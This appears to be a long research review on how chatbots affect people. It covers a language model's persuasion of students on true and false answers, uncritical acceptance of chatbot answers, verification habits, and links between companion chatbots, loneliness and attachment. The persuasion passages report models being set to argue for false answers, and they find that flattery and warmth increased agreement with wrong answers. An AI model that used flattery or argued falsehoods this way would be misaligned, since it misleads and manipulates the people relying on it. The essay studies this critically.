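If people were weighing the arguments, the model should have been more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. It was, but mainly with people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last discussions from all four experiments. Arguing for the truth made the model only about 1 percentage point more successful with participants who were 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points more successful with those who were 90% confident. Most of that advantage came from people who were right initially and could defend their answer. People tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where arguing for the truth gave the model little advantage.

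The researchers also tested a prediction, based on the elaboration likelihood model, that an assistant with a bad record would make students think harder about its next argument, so its false claims would lose more influence than its true ones. Experiment 1 did not support this prediction. As measured by changes in confidence, true arguments had a significantly smaller advantage over false ones when the assistant had always been wrong than when it had always been right. Perhaps students used its record as a shortcut and discounted whatever it told them. However, the groups were small, and there was no significant difference in whether students switched answers.

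The model's odds of success were about 2.5 times higher when its opening message contained flattery, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. Appeals to authority, which the theory would also class as a cue, were associated with failure. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to authority when participants resisted. A better test of the theory would vary the flattery at random and check whether it worked best on people low in need for cognition.

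### Need for cognition and expertise

After the last discussion, students in the first three experiments filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale. It has ten subscales, including need for cognition, attitudes to advertising and premeditation (thinking before acting). In the pooled data, the model's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each additional SD on the whole scale (p = .005). When the experiments were analysed separately, the estimates were similar in size, but only the one from Experiment 3, which had by far the most students, was statistically significant.

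Need for cognition accounted for most of this. Its effect was also 3.9 points per SD, but in the opposite direction. That makes a gap of 7.8 points between students one SD below the mean and students one SD above it. If the average success rate is 70%, the chatbot would persuade 74% of the first group and 66% of the second. If we picked one student at random from each group, both would give in or both would hold out 58% of the time. In 25% of pairs, only the student who enjoys hard thinking less would give in, and in 17%, only the one who enjoys it more would.

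The size of the gap also depends on how persuasive the model is. The 3.9 points are an average over many conversations. In Experiment 2, the model succeeded nearly 90% of the time, so the same difference in odds would come to about 2 points per SD.

With ten independent subscales, the chance that at least one would reach p < .05 by luck is about 40%, so Jones and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. After correction, need for cognition still predicted how far students' confidence moved towards the model's answer (p = .009), but narrowly missed significance for whether they switched to it (p = .054). Both measures come from the same conversations and the estimates point the same way, so this difference in significance means little. A more positive attitude to advertising and less premeditation were also associated with persuasion, but not significantly after the correction.

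The analysis of traits was exploratory. The students all came from one American university and had nothing to gain from answering correctly. The analysis also controlled for whether the model argued for a true or a false answer, so the result is an average over both. If careful thinkers resisted false arguments but were more open to true ones, the two effects would have partly cancelled out. We can't tell from the average whether the second half of the theory's prediction is correct.

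Students who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly were more accurate and more confident on the first round of questions, but the model persuaded them just as often as other students, and slightly more often in probability. The researchers suggest that a willingness to think carefully may protect people better than knowledge of the subject.

That conclusion may underestimate expertise. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the comparison was mostly between students who knew nothing about a subject and students who had taken a course in it. The researchers also chose the discussion questions according to each student's confidence, so a student who knew some physics would have discussed a question that was difficult for her and lost much of her advantage. The finding applies to people who know a little about a subject and meet a question at the edge of their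 knowledge. A professional physicist discussing a familiar problem might do much better.

### Cognitive surrender

The students in these experiments had to hear the model's argument, whereas people outside the laboratory first decide whether to ask for an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied both that decision and what people did with the answer. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

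Their participants solved seven problems similar to the sourdough question, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on the same screen. The researchers secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time. Participants with access opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

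People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer wrongly. They were more confident overall than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were mistakes people already tended to make on these problems, and people working alone got more than half of them wrong, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Following the chatbot also wasn't necessarily thoughtless, since someone who expects to get half of these problems wrong might reasonably believe ChatGPT would do better. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a superior system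 can be sensible.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of surrender. In the first study, each additional SD of trust was associated with 1.6 times higher odds of opening the chat and 3.5 times higher odds of following wrong advice. However, participants rated their trust after the task, and nobody had told them which answers were wrong. Someone who had just relied on the chatbot seven times might report trusting it partly because of that.

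People high in need for cognition opened the chat less often (odds 0.65 times as high per SD) and were more accurate on the problems where it was set to be wrong (odds 1.86 times as high per SD, a difference of up to 14 percentage points). Once they had opened the chat, they were not significantly less likely to follow its advice. In the second study, with 485 people, need for cognition did not significantly predict either opening the chat (p = .101) or following its advice once it was open. The paper also reports a highly significant difference in need for cognition between frequent and infrequent users. Judging by the reported statistics, however, this test seems to have counted every answer as if it came from a separate person, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

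These results are numerically close to the finding that need for cognition helped students resist a model's arguments, though they seem to contradict it. A drop from 70% to 66% multiplies the odds of persuasion by about 0.84. In the second study, the coefficient for following advice corresponds to the same odds ratio (p = .161). The estimate in the first study was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.51. The chatbot experiments were too small to detect an effect of the size that Jones and colleagues found. Together, the results suggest that people who enjoy thinking are somewhat less likely to ask a chatbot for the answer and perhaps slightly less likely to accept it if they do.

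### Who checks a chatbot's answers?

Another defence is to look the answer up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each participant saw three wrong answers. Participants could question the chatbot, open a web search or consult anything else, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned a small bonus for each question.

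Most people were consistent. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites (those without AI answers) for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Which question they were answering made almost no difference to whether they checked. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking only under certain conditions. People may believe they judge each answer on its merits when they are mostly following a habit.

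People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. One participant used ChatGPT all day, "so I kind of blindly trust it". As in the studies of cognitive surrender, the researchers measured trust after the task. They did not measure need for cognition, so it is unknown whether the 82 constant checkers enjoy thinking.

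People who checked more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and some participants may have stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. Chatbot literacy, measured by how well people said they understood seven AI terms, did not predict checking. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times higher for each standard deviation increase in literacy. The researchers suggest that literacy helps people evaluate what they find, rather than making them look more often.

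People who felt they knew the topic, by contrast, were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. This is similar to the finding on self-rated expertise. The wrong answers were common misconceptions, so they would have sounded right to someone who knew a little. General scepticism didn't solve the problem, because people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

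The experiment also varied one of the cues in the elaboration likelihood model. Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!". They agreed with wrong answers more than the other participants did (a coefficient of 0.72, p = .030). The effect on agreement with right answers was almost the same size (0.66) but not significant (p = .057), so Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong. A simpler explanation is that warmth increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong, as the model would predict for a cue.

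### Is need for cognition the cause?

The apparent effect of need for cognition may come from a trait that tends to accompany it, most obviously intelligence. Shaw and Nave gave their participants a two-minute reasoning test. In the first study, the odds of following wrong advice were about a quarter as high for each standard deviation increase in score, a much larger effect than need for cognition had. In the second study, however, the test did not predict following advice.

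Need for cognition and reasoning scores were only weakly correlated in the first study (no more than 0.19 in either direction), so need for cognition is unlikely to have been just another measure of reasoning ability there. But a two-minute reasoning test is a rough measure and could miss much of the overlap. Jones and colleagues did not measure intelligence, so they can't separate it from need for cognition.

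Education is a less likely explanation for the result because everyone in the analysis was an undergraduate at the same university. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether need for cognition matters as much among people who left school at 16.

People who enjoy thinking may simply have paid more attention to an experiment full of puzzles. The researchers removed students who failed attention checks, but a student can pass these and still not care about solving the puzzles. In the third study of cognitive surrender, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Because the payment and feedback came together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from extra effort. If effort is what matters, need for cognition may predict resistance mainly when nothing is at stake, and the difference could shrink when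 people ask about their own health or money.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, enjoying thinking should be of little use to people who have no time to think. In the second study, a limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered accuracy, but there was no sign that it changed the relation between need for cognition and following advice (p = .576). This was a weak test, because the relation itself was too small to detect reliably.

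The wording of the questionnaire may also matter. Every need for cognition item in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale describes a dislike of thinking, such as preferring tasks that take little thought. Someone who tends to agree with any statement would score low on need for cognition and might also agree with the assistant. But self-control did not stand out as a predictor even though its items are worded similarly, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation.

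A related problem is that need for cognition questionnaires may measure two things. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) gave 770 Italian adults a six-item version and found that the four positive items, such as preferring complex problems, formed one group and the two negative items another. If that is generally true, the American students' results may show only that people who dislike thinking are easier to persuade, not that people who love it are harder to persuade than those who merely don't mind it.

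The students also filled in the scale after the discussions, and being talked out of several answers may make someone less keen on difficult problems. Using AI could also change how people think over a longer period. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that students who trust generative AI use it more routinely, and that routine use reduces their reflection and their need to understand things. If so, low enjoyment of thinking would be partly a result of relying on chatbots.

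*Talk2AI* measured traits and opinion change in the right order to investigate this. Its participants had four conversations, a week apart, about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Before each conversation, they completed questionnaires on need for cognition, the Big Five and trust in language models, and afterwards they reported how far their opinion had changed. The paper presents the dataset and does not report whether any trait predicted persuasion, but the data are public.

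The question may still be hard to answer from this study, because participants estimated their own opinion change and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 finished and passed the quality checks, and those who disliked effort were probably more likely to drop out. Participants also had to write at least 50 words in their first message, and the website encouraged them to challenge the chatbot's reasoning. These instructions could have made everyone act a little more like someone high in need for cognition, which would make any difference between people harder to detect.

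## Are lonely people more affected by chatbots?

Chatbot use may be partly responsible for low enjoyment of thinking. Separating cause from effect is even harder with loneliness, which can rise or fall within months. If a survey finds that a chatbot's heaviest users are lonely, they may have turned to it for company, or it may have made them lonelier.

Neither explanation would show that lonely people are more susceptible, because the same chatbot would have to change them more than it changes people who aren't lonely.

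### Do lonely people use chatbots more for company?

Lonely people are more affected by chatbots, but the difference is small. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so not all of it was for company.

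People who felt more emotionally isolated or less socially connected in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next. Folk told 404 Media that isolation had a small effect on later use.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, studied 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to user-created characters. People who reported smaller circles of close friends and family were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots (a coefficient of −0.03 for network size). Only about 12% of the sample gave that reason, and the coefficient probably means a difference of three percentage points for each standard deviation of network size. People with smaller circles also shared more personal information with their characters (−0.10), but they didn't use the chatbots more intensively. Single people were slightly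 less likely than others to name companionship as their main reason.

Conversations with a chatbot can be more personal than a user's main reason for using it suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' full sample, 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. The 237 participants who donated their chat histories sought emotional or social support in 80% of the sessions, though people willing to share private chats may be unusual.

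Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Companionship made up only 12% of the reasons users gave for starting, compared with 31% for curiosity about the technology. Lonelier people had longer sessions, but the correlation was 0.10, so loneliness accounted for 1% of the variation in session length. Loneliness was not significantly correlated with how often people used their chatbots.

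### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

Folk and Dunn also found that when people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. Folk described this effect as small, about the same size as the effect of isolation on use.

Folk cautioned against calling the two effects a spiral, because something else in a person's life could be increasing both isolation and chatbot use. Even if each does increase the other, small effects would fade almost at once unless something else kept them going. Suppose, for illustration, that each effect is 0.1 SDs. Someone who becomes one SD more isolated would use chatbots 0.1 SDs more four months later, and that extra use would add 0.01 SDs of isolation four months after that.

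The result also depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes on a broader measure of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests this is because social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect a few months of chatting to change. That is plausible, but single questions are also noisier, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

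An experiment that took chatbots away gives better evidence about cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

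Loneliness fell by 0.10 SDs more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = .028). If loneliness scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would be at about the 46th percentile for loneliness in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SDs (p = .016), though only 442 people answered that survey.

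Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of conversation topics. During the two weeks without it, participants met more people in person and reported more social support. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. If Zhao and colleagues are right about the cause, a chatbot can make someone slightly lonelier, even without an emotional bond, by removing small reasons to talk to other people.

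Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and those who expected a break to be good for them may have answered accordingly. However, their mood and general well-being did not significantly improve, though they probably would have if people were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Dropout was uneven, with 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group completing the final survey. Everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer the most dependent users may well have refused.

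The effect of giving up AI on loneliness did not depend on how much time people spent with AI each day, but it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts (an extra 0.109 SDs for each SD of account age, p = .021). Taken literally, this estimate implies that giving up AI did almost nothing for people whose accounts were one SD newer than average and reduced loneliness by about 0.2 SDs for those whose accounts were one SD older. Zhao and colleagues compared participants by their AI use, not their initial loneliness, so the experiment supports the claim that chatbots affect loneliness but doesn't test whether they affect lonely people more.

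Experiments that give people a chatbot have not found the same harm. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation over four weeks.

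These results don't contradict the deactivation experiment. With about 78 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano had a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 SDs, but would probably have missed one of 0.10. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is also little time for a chatbot to replace conversations with friends. Zhao and colleagues found larger effects among people who had used ChatGPT for longer.

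A longer study of Character.AI users suggests that time with other people matters, but doesn't show which change came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still intensive users spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17). These users in turn had lower well-being, after adjusting for well-being at the start.

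The resulting link between early use and later well-being was tiny, at −0.02 or −0.03 depending on the analysis. The same survey measured in-person contact, current chatbot use and final well-being, so chatbots may have taken time away from friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have carried on using chatbots. The deactivation experiment makes the first explanation more believable, since participants saw others more when they had to stop using chatbots.

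### Do chatbots change lonely people more?

Guingrich and Graziano expected vulnerable people to report a greater impact from three weeks with Replika. They divided the Replika users into two groups based on their loneliness, neuroticism, self-esteem, social health and number of mental health conditions on the first day. The 31 people in the more vulnerable group reported no greater impact on their social lives than the other 47 did (p = .40).

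That is weak evidence against the idea that lonely people are more susceptible. A comparison of 31 people with 47 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 SDs or more, which is larger than almost any trait effect described so far. Loneliness was also just one of five ingredients, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The participants were mostly ordinary adults from a research website, and few were likely to be severely isolated.

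Using Replika for three weeks didn't create much of a habit. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of Replika users said they had kept using it, while 62% of word-game players said they had kept playing.

Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) tested loneliness as a moderator more directly in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a survey of 666 Chinese users of AI companions. They asked how far talking to the companion met users' basic psychological needs to feel free to be themselves, connected and capable. They also measured emotional dependence with statements about failing to cut down, feeling irritable without the companion and sometimes putting it ahead of real people.

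Users whose needs were better met by their AI companion were more dependent on it, and this relation was stronger among lonelier users. Each standard deviation (SD) of need satisfaction went with about 0.23 SDs more dependence among users one SD below the average for loneliness, and 0.41 SDs more among those one SD above it. The difference was statistically significant (interaction coefficient = 0.086, p = .005).

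Most of the sample used one of five named companion apps, and among those 583 people the interaction was smaller and not significant (0.057, p = .083). It was much larger among the 83 people who used various other products (0.373), so the full-sample result depends a good deal on this small group. The estimates for the five apps also ranged from slightly negative to 0.173. Liu, Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their moderation finding depends on the platform and needs replication.

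Even a solid interaction in this survey would be only indirect evidence of susceptibility, because nobody assigned people to a more or less satisfying companion. People may rate a chatbot as more satisfying because they already depend on it, and this tendency may be stronger among lonely people. Loneliness on its own correlated at only 0.19 with dependence, and it predicted almost nothing after adjustment for need satisfaction and how human the companion seemed.

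An average effect close to zero could still hide benefits for some people and harm to others. To look for such differences, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes sorted their 404 companion users into seven types, based on how they used chatbots, how lonely they were, whether their use was problematic and other characteristics. Users with similar patterns of use had very different social lives. Some seemed to have gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of becoming more isolated.

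These types are a useful description of users, but they don't show that chatbots had opposite effects on different people. The method, k-means clustering, divides any set of people into as many groups as the researcher asks for. The researchers chose seven partly by statistical fit and partly because the groups were easy to interpret. Since loneliness helped to define the groups, some were bound to be lonelier than others. The survey took place only once, so a confident user may have been just as confident before downloading the app.

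In the same survey, a statistical model accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use of chatbots all contributed, but the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Spending an hour a night with a companion chatbot is therefore a weak sign of loneliness, and a less useful one than being unable to stop after trying.

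### Wanting company and seeing a mind in the chatbot

In Guingrich and Graziano's study, the only group who reported a greater impact from Replika were people who anthropomorphised it, attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or consciousness to it. Lonely people did not report a greater impact, and loneliness on the first day was unrelated to how much people later anthropomorphised the chatbot (a correlation of 0.03). However, people with a stronger wish for connection tended to anthropomorphise it more (a correlation of 0.40). The researchers measured this wish by asking people how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now".

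Someone can be lonely without wanting company at that moment. People who have been lonely for a long time often come to distrust others and stop seeking contact. A student who has just moved to a new city may not be very lonely yet but may badly want someone to talk to, and might be quicker to treat a chatbot as a person.

This could also explain why earlier experiments did link loneliness with anthropomorphism. Guingrich and Graziano describe one in which researchers told people they were likely to end up alone, and another in which people wrote about a time they had felt lonely. Both groups then attributed more human qualities to machines. These tasks may create a sudden wish for company rather than lasting loneliness. In another study they cite, attachment anxiety, which also involves wanting closeness, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

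The researchers then ran a mediation analysis to test whether anthropomorphism accounted for the link between wanting connection and reporting an impact. The coefficient was 0.54 from wanting connection to anthropomorphism and 0.30 from anthropomorphism to reported impact. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.16, a little over half of the total effect of 0.29. The remaining effect was not statistically significant.

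The impact of using Replika was mostly positive. People who anthropomorphised it more were more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. But they scored no differently on a separate 18-item measure of social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire didn't measure, or they may have overestimated how much the chatbot had helped them.

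Some people attributed human qualities even to the word games, perhaps imagining an opponent, and they also reported that the games had affected their social lives more. The coefficient from anthropomorphism to reported impact was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Attributing human qualities to a word game is unlikely to improve anyone's friendships. More likely, some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked about, and this could also explain part of the link in the Replika group.

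The link between wanting company and anthropomorphism was clear for Replika but almost absent for the word games (0.08), so a general habit of giving high ratings can't easily explain it. This half of the pathway is better supported than the other, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to want company or to see the chatbot as human, so another characteristic might explain both.

Replika may also have made people want company more. After one week, its users scored 1.95 out of 5 on wanting connection, compared with 1.46 among the people playing word games. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the third. The study doesn't show whether any such increase led people to call a friend or open the app again.

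Liu, Shih and colleagues also found that anthropomorphism predicted emotional dependence more strongly than loneliness did. People who saw their companion as more human felt it met more of their needs and were more dependent on it. The total coefficient was 0.565, which is large for this field. However, the questionnaires overlapped. The anthropomorphism questionnaire included an item on whether the companion could understand subtle meanings, and the dependence questionnaire included one on whether it really understood the user as a person. People who agreed with one would tend to agree with the other.

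### Why might a small social network matter more than feeling lonely?

Loneliness describes how people feel about their relationships, while network size is closer to a count of who is available. A man with a wife, three siblings and a weekly football team can feel lonely, but if he starts talking to a chatbot until two in the morning, somebody will probably notice. His friends can also tell him if the chatbot gives him bad advice about his marriage. Someone who is content with a single friend may not feel lonely but has fewer people to offer a second opinion, and may have nobody when that friend is away.

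Having few social contacts could also change what a person loses by using a chatbot. In the deactivation experiment, people who couldn't ask ChatGPT asked relatives and colleagues. Someone with no one nearby doesn't have that option, so a chatbot may not replace much human contact for them. But losing one regular conversation matters more to a person who has only two a week than to someone who has twenty.

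The evidence that network size matters is strongest for how people use chatbots. On Character.AI, people with small networks were more likely to seek companionship and more willing to disclose personal information. Network size was also far more strongly related to well-being than chatbot use was, with a coefficient of about 0.5. This is partly because the well-being questionnaire included questions on loneliness, social support and belonging.

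There is less evidence that a small network makes a chatbot's influence stronger. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (−0.48 when Zhang and colleagues held intensity of use constant). If small networks made people more susceptible to harm, this gap should have been wider among people with small networks, but it didn't differ significantly with network size (interaction = 0.07, p = .51). Zhang and colleagues also report a test that rules out any meaningful difference, but the confidence interval, from −0.14 to 0.28, looks too wide to justify that.

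In the Stanford study, more intense use went with higher well-being, and more strongly so among people with smaller social networks. The average coefficient for intensity was 0.25, and its interaction with network size was −0.11. The coefficient was therefore about 0.36 for people whose networks were one SD smaller than average and about 0.14 for people whose networks were one SD larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own summary of the research, instead states that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being.

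Zhang and colleagues interpret the same interaction to mean that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends. Both interpretations fit the data, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which is right. People with few friends may have gained more from their chatbots, or those who were already happier may have had the energy to use them a lot.

The results also depended on how people used the chatbot. Among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, intensity of use was almost unrelated to well-being, and those who disclosed more had lower well-being. The conversations with the most disclosure often concerned distress, and 18% of them included suicidal thoughts. Many of these users were probably confiding in a chatbot because they were already in trouble. The patterns for intensity and disclosure appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main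 reason for use, not by their own descriptions of the chatbot.

### Could lonely people benefit the most?

Lonely people may be more affected by chatbots. Liu, Shih and colleagues cite a large survey of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being, and the association was strongest among the very lonely. We would expect the opposite if companions mainly harmed lonely people. Similarly, in the result for intensity of use on Character.AI, people with small social networks showed the stronger positive relation.

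Surveys of current users can exaggerate benefits, because people who get nothing from an app tend to delete it. Of the 439 people Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. If lonely people who are disappointed by a companion quit quickly, surveys of the remaining users will make it seem that companions suit lonely people especially well.

Experiments don't have this problem, and some have found benefits. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot programme talked to a chatbot and became less lonely. The pilot is harder to interpret because people often join such programmes when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved without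 the chatbot.

A recent trial had less favourable results. Folk, Dunn and their colleagues randomly assigned university students to message a supportive chatbot, message a randomly chosen fellow student, or keep a journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science, loneliness fell most among those who messaged another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than journaling did.

But the trial didn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* notes that the chatbot appeared to improve students' negative moods. Dunn added that university students have many chances to meet people, so AI companions might be more valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults.

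Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers measured loneliness at different times. Suppose a lonely woman's score on a 100-point loneliness scale drops from 70 to 60 for an hour after each conversation with a chatbot, while a less lonely neighbour's drops from 30 to 27. An experiment measuring both of them straight afterwards would show that the lonely woman benefited more. Now suppose that her evening chats gradually replace phone calls to her sister, and her usual score rises from 70 to 73 over six months. A survey covering the past few months would show harm. Both results would be correct, and the brief relief could lead to the later harm by giving her a reason to return to the chatbot.

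Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that reached a similar view. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, warned users not to assume that what feels good now will be good for them in the long run. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes another way for comfort and harm to coexist, in which a chatbot's support may reassure lonely students while getting used to such easy conversations makes them more uncomfortable with real people.

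A chatbot's effect on a lonely person may also depend on what it replaces, since it may be better than an empty evening but worse than an evening with a friend. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace meals. By this reasoning, a housebound man with no visitors could gain more from a chatbot than anyone else, while an equally lonely student who uses one to avoid her flatmates could end up worse off. A study that put people like these in the same "lonely" group might find no effect.

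Lonely people also have more room to improve. Someone who already scores near the bottom of a loneliness scale can't score much lower after using a chatbot. Part of the larger benefit among lonely people may therefore come from the scale. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare lonely people who used a chatbot with equally lonely people who didn't.

People can also feel better and become dependent at the same time. In the Chinese survey, the people whose needs the companion met best were also the most dependent on it, perhaps more so if they were lonely. Researchers studying the same lonely users might therefore conclude that they benefit most or that they are most at risk, depending on whether they asked only about well-being or only about dependence. The Association for Psychological Science reports that it is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

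## How does attachment style shape bonds with chatbots?

Two equally lonely people can want different things from a chatbot. One may want repeated reassurance that somebody cares, while the other may want to talk without letting anyone get close. According to attachment theory, such differences come from what people have learned to expect from those they depend on.

### From infants to adults

John Bowlby proposed that infants are born with a system that makes them seek out a caregiver when they are frightened or upset. For example, a one-year-old in a park might crawl away from her father to look at a pigeon, hurry back when a dog barks, and set off again once she has calmed down. Her father is a safe haven when she is distressed and a secure base from which she can explore. She also tries to stay near him (proximity maintenance) and cries if he leaves (separation distress). Psychologists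 use these four functions to distinguish an attachment bond from ordinary liking.

Children also adapt to the care they get. A child whose caregiver responds unpredictably may cling and protest to get a response, while one who is regularly rebuffed may learn to hide her distress and cope alone. In 1987, Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver argued that romantic love works in a similar way, with some adults clinging to their partners and others keeping a distance. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an adult's attachment style as moderately stable but open to change through new relationships, especially in young adulthood.

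A chatbot could appeal to anxious and avoidant people for different reasons. To someone high in attachment anxiety, a friend who takes four hours to answer a message may seem to be losing interest. A chatbot answers within seconds, even at three in the morning, and will answer the same question repeatedly. Someone high in avoidance may care more about not having to give anything in return. They can describe a miserable day and then close the window without explaining why. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that AI companions are unusual in combining the constant availability of a pet or an object with the empathy people expect from one another.

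But the theory could also predict the reverse. An anxious person might experience an outage, or a change in the chatbot's manner after an update, as another abandonment. Someone who dislikes depending on people might also dislike depending on software.

### Attachment anxiety

The evidence is strongest for attachment anxiety. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) surveyed 504 Chinese users with an average age of about 22. They measured problematic use with six questions, including whether people had tried and failed to cut down. Attachment anxiety correlated with problematic use at 0.475, compared with 0.19 between loneliness and emotional dependence in the Chinese survey of companion users. Problematic use averaged 2.1 out of 5, so the typical respondent reported few problems.

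That correlation is much smaller after accounting for other characteristics. People with more attachment anxiety were also more inclined to anthropomorphise, agreeing more with statements such as "I think AI is alive". Among people with an average tendency to anthropomorphise, each extra point of attachment anxiety was associated with 0.260 extra points of problematic use. The paper labels this figure β, but given the spread of the scores it must be in raw points, equivalent to about 0.20 SDs.

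Heng and Zhang thought that anxious people use chatbots problematically because they become emotionally attached to them. They measured emotional attachment with four questions about the strength of the bond. Each point of anxiety was associated with 0.445 points of emotional attachment, and each point of emotional attachment with 0.384 points of problematic use. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.171, about two thirds of the total effect of 0.260, and leaves a direct effect of 0.089. The paper reports the indirect share as 38.7%, which doesn't match its coefficients.

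This mediation result is less informative than it looks, because emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.799. The two questionnaires may largely measure the same thing, which is how involved someone is with a chatbot. The survey also can't show that the insecurity came before the chatbot use, as *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out. Trials that record attachment scores before a month of chatbot use, as Fang and colleagues did, can at least establish which came first.

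Anxiously attached users may be at risk mainly if they also tend to anthropomorphise. Heng and Zhang's coefficients imply that each additional point of anxiety was associated with about 0.42 more points of problematic use among people one standard deviation above average in anthropomorphic tendency, but only 0.10 among those one standard deviation below. Guingrich and Graziano found a related pattern among Replika users, in which people who wanted company anthropomorphised the chatbot more.

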